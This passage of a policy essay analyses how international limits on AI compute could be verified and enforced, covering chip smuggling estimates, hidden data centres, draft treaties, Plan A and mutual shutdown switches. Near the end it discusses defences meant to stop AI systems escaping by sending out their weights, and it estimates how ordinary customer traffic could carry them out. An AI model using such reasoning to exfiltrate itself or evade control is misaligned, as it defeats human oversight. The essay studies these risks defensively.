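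Nvidia has already compared sales with site visits at one customer, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's opaque ownership may include ties to China.

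The largest prosecution concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro. American prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, the prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China. No court has yet ruled on the charges. An inspection by the manufacturer doesn't always prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips as diverted.

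Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that figure for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

| Estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
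| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The first method depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling if the detection rate is 10% as it does if the rate is 80%.

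The estimates also agree partly because they share a source. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It combined this data with press reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on this work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

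Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons too. Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but of much smaller amounts. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

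Beijing could probably find many of the chips smuggled into China if it wanted to, because selling them is legal there and dealers advertise them openly. It could also leave some out of a declaration, and American sales records would not reveal the omission. Chips also leave American oversight without being smuggled. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, describes a gap in enforcement that let Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries buy controlled chips, and nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases.

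### Chips that report their location

Besides visits by inspectors, Scher and Thiergart consider having chips prove their location remotely through on-chip attestation. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China.

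The check can show that a chip has moved or stopped responding, but it can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. Like other forms of attestation, it also fails if someone extracts the chip's key.

The Trump administration recommended location checks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) noted that the details were still unclear. The American rules of January 2026 on selling certain chips to China rely on paperwork and testing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the rules require chipmakers to identify their customers, make sure those customers identify theirs, and certify that the sites are secure against theft. Lucid Computing has not yet published results from its location test.

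### What gives a secret site away

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, identifies cooling equipment as the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Satellites can photograph this equipment, as well as construction work and power lines. The review concludes that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but detection becomes intractable as sites get smaller.

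Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at 130 megawatts, so a site with 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, counting only those labelled as data centres. A secret project could therefore occupy a building that passes for an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI's public catalogue, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

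Power use becomes a weaker clue to a hidden data centre every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would cut the 130 megawatts to about 32 in three years. They also note that some naval reactors produce more than that, so a government might generate the power away from the public grid. Sensors that detect underground digging may be unable to tell a data centre from another kind of bunker.

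Purchasing records and workers can also expose hidden chips and data centres. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on thousands of procurement documents published by the Chinese military, finds that the military is buying advanced American chips. A secret project would avoid publishing its orders, but it would still need suppliers, builders and engineers. If each of 500 people had a 0.2% chance of exposing the project in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. This assumes that each person decides independently, but fear can silence a whole workforce, as it may have done in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

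### What 300,000 hidden chips could do

The 300,000 H100-equivalents missing from the invented census are close to the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. If they ran at 40% of their peak for 100 days, they would perform

300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is about twice the size of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, but far less than a great power could do in the open. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a unified American project could complete a run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The hidden chips would need 79 years to complete a run of that size.

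In one place, 300,000 H100s would draw about 390 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Smaller violations need far fewer chips.

| Size of the forbidden run, in FLOP | H100-equivalents needed to finish it in 100 days |
| --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 290 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 |

Satellites can still find most sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a site of that size could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a ban with a threshold much lower than that. To enforce the 10^24 FLOP threshold that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, inspectors would have to find groups of a few hundred chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building.

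Whether a hidden run matters also depends on what the declared chips are doing. In a complete pause, only the secret project advances, so its absolute size determines how soon it becomes dangerous. If the agreement lets declared developers continue at a limited speed, the secret project also has to outpace them. The next table applies Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

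| Declared compute used for research | Hidden chips as a share of it | Hidden project's relative research speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.87 million (half of OpenAI's at the end of 2025) | 34% | 59% |
| 10 million (half of a world stock of 20 million) | 3% | 17% |
| 100 million (half of the stock that Plan A assumes for early 2029) | 0.3% | 5% |

The last two rows apply only if the declared developers share their results, as Plan A would require. The secret project could then read them too. A reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not, which is why the plan lets declared compute grow while restricting better algorithms.

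As declared compute grows, a hidden stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the total. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about 300,000 every two weeks. But in Gan's model, growth in declared compute also shortens the response window. Negotiators would therefore let declared compute grow if they most feared a secret project, and freeze it if they most feared an open breakout.

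### Would Plan A find 98.5% of the chips?

Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, reports that the AI Futures Project team expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. He concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but that doesn't follow from the team's estimate.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes it in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The figure of 98.5% roughly matches the pessimistic end of that range, and there is presumably about a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more.

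If China, which has about 10% of the world's AI compute, hid 1.4% of the world's total from inspectors, it would be hiding 14% of its own.

The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.4% to 8% of the world's stock has already been smuggled past American export controls. The low end of that range is as large as the high end of the share that Plan A is estimated to miss. Inspectors inside China should catch more than export controls do, but nobody has tested how much more. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. That figure describes where chips are now, when owners have no treaty to evade.

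According to Alexander, the team calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate does not cover how long the project could stay secret. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. If that happens, counting chips would delay a hidden project by much less than a decade. Another commenter thinks such an algorithm is unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

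### Does counting chips mean watching everyone?

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Plan A would accept "real-time universal monitoring of all compute" to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Others have called the plan a global panopticon.

Alexander replies that the rules apply to chip factories, companies that buy AI chips, and data centres, all of which would register and admit inspectors. He compares these rules to the American ones for drugs such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. A laptop contains nothing like an H100, which he prices at $40,000. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly use that many.

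He concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. From about 2030, it would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, governments might have to limit sales or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop those that spread it.

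The reply is convincing for rules that apply only to large clusters. It gets weaker as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, and Alexander himself thinks such agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough. Governments that tried to enforce a ban anyway would have to inspect universities, small companies and eventually homes, which is the surveillance critics fear.

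## Draft agreements to cap or pause AI

Before inspectors can enforce a limit on computing, governments have to agree on the limit, who settles disputes and when the restrictions end. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI wrote out such a treaty article by article. They admit that no government is ready to sign it, but a full text lets readers check whether the terms fit together.

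### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people went on using the models they already have.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
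| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared and monitored site |
| Running existing models | Allowed, under monitoring at declared sites |

The cap is well below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

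Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Eight such clusters working together could therefore finish a forbidden run in three months. This would be a violation because the draft counts linked clusters as one, but inspectors would have to discover the link. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

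Each government would have 120 days to move all larger clusters to declared sites and hand over a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their data centres, but if inspectors couldn't confirm what a site was computing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Until the technical checks are ready, that requirement could be expensive.

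The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, training cheaper or AI chips more efficient. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They are less confident about spotting a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers.

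A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Penalties would range from extra monitoring to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that they were being used to build superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

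### Plan A keeps building

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario describing what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States and China jointly regulate AI companies, which work at audited sites and have to publish their research. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, the two governments pause development until 2040. The plan relies on a nearly complete count of the world's chips and on each country's ability to shut down the other's chips.

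A five-year pause is more than twice as long as the 25.5 months that a pause can last in Gan's main example even when both countries do equal, verified safety research.

Plan A would let companies keep developing AI under supervision for years, whereas the MIRI draft would stop them at once. Supervised development would give companies more reason to cooperate and let researchers study stronger systems before the pause. But both countries would also have expert-level AI by 2035, which would make a breakout from the pause faster and more tempting.

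### Waiting for a warning sign

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

A conditional treaty could appeal to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. If one government expects an alarming audit and another doesn't, the second can sign without expecting to lose much, because it gives up its freedom only in a case it considers unlikely.

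The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as alarming. Scholefield and colleagues report that even small changes in the wording of a test question can change a model's score. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is different from helping a novice make a weapon. One researcher they cite suggests agreeing in advance on a test that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help.

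Some audits need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. The United States and China would then each have to accept findings about the other's models from the other's own institute.

A warning may also come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a co-author of the MIRI draft, argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with a copy can run it on a cluster of only a few chips. If a dangerous model triggers the treaty, governments would start by limiting large training runs just when they also needed to control small computers.

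Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting the trigger well below the level of AI ability they fear, and by registering chips and training inspectors in advance. But a government would then bear much of the cost and exposure of inspection before anyone had agreed to stop.

### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Any threshold negotiators choose will have to fall as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

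To stay equally strict, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years at the slowest of those rates, and in less than 14 months at the fastest. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, so at that point the MIRI draft's limit on clusters would no longer prevent unmonitored training runs from exceeding its limit on training.

This is why Scher and colleagues would, reluctantly, restrict research. They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about 7-fold. That equals nearly two years of progress at the rate of 3-fold a year. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such discovery.

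One commenter on Plan A would reverse its policy on chips and algorithms, tightly limiting the supply of chips and leaving ideas unrestricted. The commenter expects a lack of computing power to slow research anyway, and guesses that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. This approach would avoid policing researchers, but it would work badly if a major advance needed few experiments.

Plan A's requirement to publish research is also controversial. A critic in the same discussion wanted penalties for spreading new methods, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on the transformer, which Google researchers had published. A Plan A co-author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them and could limit the harm.

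Keeping efficient algorithms secret wouldn't solve the problem between the American and Chinese governments either. The critic's version of the treaty would put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant noted that both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Restrictions on publishing would keep the method from companies and smaller states, but the treaty depends most on restraint by the two governments, and both would have the method.

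Research limits may be harder to enforce than limits on chips. Barnett expects that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. Interviewing scientists would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak to help much in building superintelligence, so they allowed people to keep running them. A year later, Barnett described companies as racing to automate AI research. If they succeed before governments sign an agreement, it will also have to control what existing models do, which the MIRI draft treats as much harder than controlling training.

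### Who decides when the two sides disagree

The Plan A scenario includes a dispute in 2031 over continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills after its release. After a Chinese company makes progress on it, American regulators want a ban because tests done before release would no longer show what the model could do. Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other by telephone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

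A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that leaders can already do this without an agreement. Plan A has detailed rules for making computing visible but no procedure for deciding what to forbid. The critic asks whether the two countries are supposed to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Adding a procedure would not be easy, because two members can deadlock and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

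One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen correctly. He said the team would accept a better system if someone proposed one, and that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival before they knew how the two sides would settle disputes. The author is probably right that better information would help. But the scenario doesn't explain why Xi gives way, and a government would want to know before signing what would happen if he didn't.

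Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an executive council that could act only if both agreed. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, so continual learning would be forbidden in those runs by default. Either government could veto adding it to the approved list.

The same voting rule works badly for the cap itself. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A government that benefited from the higher cap could refuse, and the cap would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. The treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both governments voted to keep it unchanged, reversing the default much as the snapback procedure did for sanctions on Iran.

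The draft's most serious gap is that the council must approve each inspection of a suspected secret site, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single member such a veto. The MIRI council would presumably also need both countries' votes to find either government in violation.

Inspectors would still be at declared sites, and both governments would keep their satellites and spies. But if Washington suspected a hidden Chinese data centre and Beijing refused an inspection, Washington would have to either do nothing or act alone under the draft, with sanctions or ultimately force. Scher and colleagues argue that openly stating the right to use force improves deterrence and lets the treaty restrict its misuse. That may be true for a small country outside the agreement, but an attack by one nuclear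 power on another's data centres would be extremely dangerous whatever the two had promised about retaliation.

Neither government has much reason to protect people outside the bargain. Plan A allows some private use of AI, in which companies don't store users' conversations. According to the critic, it caps fully private use worldwide at 100,000 H100-equivalents and computing without such privacy at 100 billion. The two governments could drop this small protection without breaking their promises to each other on compute. The plan's author replied that it would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. Users would still need courts or legislatures to enforce the privacy rule.

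### How the limits end

The restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after safety researchers have solved relevant problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored AI project. If lifting the restrictions requires a council vote, either government could keep them in force indefinitely.

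Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in nine treaties on arms and the environment. None sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, which had no end date. Under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, a member at war can't leave until the war is over.

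Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap. The grades are his own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy as a sign of lower risk | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
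| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition for relaxing the limits, but companies would have a large financial incentive to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose. Finke describes safeguards that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without defeating them on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated them on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. People who wanted to keep the limits could also cheat, for instance by causing incidents.

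Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

This gives negotiators time to learn, but a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke notes that companies that expected the cap to lapse on a fixed date would prepare to expand before then. Under the MIRI draft, a government could instead obstruct by refusing to let the limits end. Negotiators could weaken both kinds of obstruction by agreeing, before signing, on some modest relaxations and the evidence needed for each.

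Finke set the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up. The notice period offers much less protection against another member, which could use the four months to prepare and then start training on the day it left.

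The equipment a departing member keeps may therefore matter more than the notice it gives. The MIRI council could limit yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. Members would also need the council's approval for every sale of chipmaking machines to each other, and the council would have to consider whether the buyer might later withdraw. These terms would make it harder for a member to repeat North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

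### What each side would have to be offered

A common objection to a pause is that it freezes the current ranking of powers. The MIRI draft would do this for hardware, because China would start with far fewer chips, face limits on research into better ones and need American consent to import the machines that make them. But the draft would remove the American advantage in new models, because both countries would stop at the same cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up the American lead. Officials in both countries could therefore describe the agreement as a defeat.

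The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A to avoid falling hopelessly behind. The plan's critic doubts this, because the American lead in models is only about eight months and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, among other things. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't see the danger of being a few months behind, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Both countries might want a deal if neither was sure of winning, but in Gan's model a pause is hardest to sustain between closely matched rivals.

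China would probably ask for an equal vote and an end to American export controls. The MIRI draft offers both, and sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. Those chips would let China run existing models for its own economy, but they would also leave the United States less time to respond. Washington would therefore want the chips kept at monitored sites, perhaps with connections too slow for large-scale training.

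The United States would need access to China's chip factories as well as its data centres. It would also want American companies to keep their own data centres and their income from existing models, which the draft allows. That would soften the loss of the American lead.

Under the MIRI draft, other countries would get less. Those that joined could buy chips for permitted uses, and those that stayed out normally could not. The council could admit more members, but at first Britain, France, India and Japan would have no vote on how long the halt lasted. Offering a country a seat would give it a reason to join, but would also add another government able to veto any change.

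## Giving each side the power to shut down the other's computing

A government that still has all its chips when it leaves a pause can start racing the same day. Some designers would therefore create mutual shutdown power, which lets each party disable computing that the other depends on. The chips become a hostage, much like the damaging evidence that Schelling's kidnap victim gives his kidnapper. Cutting off supplies of new chips takes years to hurt a country that already has millions, whereas a shutdown could take effect within hours.

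### Sabotage without an agreement

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the version that needs the least cooperation. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, traces it to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it before the attempt succeeded, and that a government that expects this has less reason to try. The saboteurs might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies and other equipment, and eventually fire missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes relations between the AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

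The argument holds only if rivals can recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it. A data centre gives off much the same heat whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that improve AI. Spies inside the company might be able to tell the difference, but the governments have never agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance. According to the wiki, critics from MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that projects are hard to observe and that the red lines are unclear.

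Sabotage also has to cause a long enough delay. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, so if a run is corrupted, they may lose only the work done since the last good copy. They lose much more if the data center is destroyed, but the researchers and any copies stored elsewhere survive. A developer that expects an attack can also spread its work over several sites. And a government can't advertise its best methods of sabotage the way it can advertise its missiles, because the rival would then fix the weaknesses those methods exploit. The threat of sabotage is therefore less visible than a nuclear threat, and probably less convincing.

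The critics also fear escalation. A missile that hits a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou is an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, even if the attacker says its aims are limited. Defenders of the idea reply that it describes a danger that exists anyway, and that governments could use it as a basis for cooperation. In the mature form of the idea, which is close to what Plan A proposes, rivals would deliberately leave important sites vulnerable and might install jointly controlled off-switches.

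### Data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project calls its system "mutually assured compute destruction". In an interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that compute would keep growing during the agreement, so a race that broke out afterwards would be faster than the one the agreement had stopped. He therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to disappear if the deal ends.

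1. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, next to China. China puts its own in Canada, next to the United States.
2. The American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and the Chinese chips need messages from the United States.
3. Chip factories and robots go into special zones that the rival can also destroy easily.
4. Each country keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach, in line with what it had before the deal.
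5. If China detects an American breach, it stops sending messages and destroys the American data centres. The United States can do the same to China's.

A continue message acts as a short licence. The chip checks that the message comes from the rival government, works until the licence expires, and then stops unless a new message has arrived. Nobody has to send a stop order that the owner could block. The two governments would have to choose how long each licence lasts. With a one-day licence, a government that cheats may have almost 24 hours of computing left after its rival stops sending messages, but with a ten-minute licence, a broken cable could halt much of an economy.

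The foreign sites are meant to keep an attack from escalating. China could destroy empty buildings in Mongolia without killing anyone or striking American soil, so Kokotajlo hopes the American response would not start a world war. The strike would still be an attack on very valuable American property in a third country.

### The dry tinder objection

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building huge wooden structures inside. The plan holds back AI software from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could use those chips to design better AI systems, which would design still better ones, a process usually called an intelligence explosion.

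According to Davidson, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. Gan's square-root rule for research speed gives a factor of about three. The table applies both rules to an explosion that would take a year with 2030 chips.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration, AI Futures Project's estimate | Duration, square-root rule |
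| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

Both rules are guesses, extrapolated to an increase that nobody has observed. Some experiments may take a fixed time however many chips are available. But even under the slower estimate for 2040, the other side would have only days to respond, and a 14-hour explosion might finish before a daily licence expired.

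Banned algorithms would make the problem worse. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the members would decide which were too dangerous to use. A cheat could start using all the banned ones at once. Over the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to set off an intelligence explosion, so there would be more parties to watch.

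How much this counts against the deal depends on what would happen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 90% if it collapses with all the chips still in place. If the risk without a deal is r, the deal is worth making as long as its chance of collapse is below

(r − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05).

If r is 50%, the deal is worth making unless its chance of collapse is above 53%, but if r is 10%, even a 6% chance is too much. Davidson makes the same point with two extreme cases. Somebody who is 99% sure that a race would end in extinction loses little by making it faster, while somebody who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, so a reader who thinks a race carries a 10% risk should reject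 the plan even before considering dry tinder.

The AI Futures Project takes Davidson's objection seriously, listing it among the constructive criticisms in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Its main answer is mutual shutdown, since accumulated chips can't be used if they are shut down in time. Letting chips accumulate also has a safety benefit, because with more compute, developers can get strong results from large models that reason in readable language instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage. The project's main answer still depends on whether the shutdown would happen.

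### Would a government press the switch?

For this power to deter cheating, the injured side has to notice a breach in time, be able to carry out the shutdown, and decide to do it. If it has a 90% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of going ahead, a side that cheats faces about a 40% risk of losing its chips. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, a 32% risk is enough to deter cheating. But if successful cheating gained a side 3 points more than complying, rather than 0.7, deterrence would require a 67% risk.

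Davidson worries most about whether a country would decide to use this power. In nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because each fears retaliation, which is the desired result. Under Plan A, the same fear might stop China from responding to an American breach, because the United States would then destroy China's data centres too. China would have to choose between a race in which both sides kept their chips and a shutdown in which both lost them.

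The shutdown would also leave China further behind. Davidson gives the shares of world compute that Plan A assumes for 2040.

| | All compute, 2040 | Cold storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

If each side destroyed everything it could reach, the American lead over China would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, and both countries would be far poorer. If cold storage held about as much compute as existed before the deal, each country would lose more than 99.9% of its computing power. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

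A government might still shut down the other side's computing if it thought the alternative was extinction. Suppose China rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100 and the harm from a shutdown at 30. The shutdown is then justified only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 percentage points. It will lower the chance by less than that if the Americans have already copied their new model and can restart it elsewhere.

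Astral Codex Ten describes a defence in Plan A that is meant mainly to stop AI systems from escaping. Guards would search people for storage devices, and the data centres' connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. That seems possible at a research site, but it is harder at a site that serves customers. If a model's weights filled 10 terabytes, a site sending out a million words a second would send that much data in about three weeks of ordinary traffic. Inspectors would therefore have to check the content of the traffic as well as its speed.

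Politics could weaken the threat long before a breach. The leaders who sign the agreement may be convinced that AI could kill everyone, but their successors may not be. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against American export controls, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater. Even a few days of debate might be too long. He suggests that, as chips accumulate, governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centres after a violation without asking a human. This would make the threat much more believable but mistakes much more dangerous.

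### False alarms, stolen keys and captured hosts

If each side's monitoring system wrongly reported a serious breach once a century on average, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one false report from either side over ten years. Officials could investigate it if they had time, but an automatic system would have destroyed the data centres first. The continue messages offer a safer first step because, unlike bombing, they can be used reversibly. A government could let some of its rival's licences lapse, look at the evidence and restart the chips if it had been wrong. However, the delay would give a rival that really was cheating some extra time.

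Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that deliberately vulnerable sites may encourage pre-emption and seizure, or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear powers can wait out a crisis because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. Data centres in Mongolia would have no such protection. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to disable the switch, they would have to use it immediately or lose it. Friedman fears governments would act too quickly, while Davidson fears they wouldn't act at all. Both could be right, because leaders who would hesitate over an ambiguous breach in a quiet year might panic during a confrontation over Taiwan.

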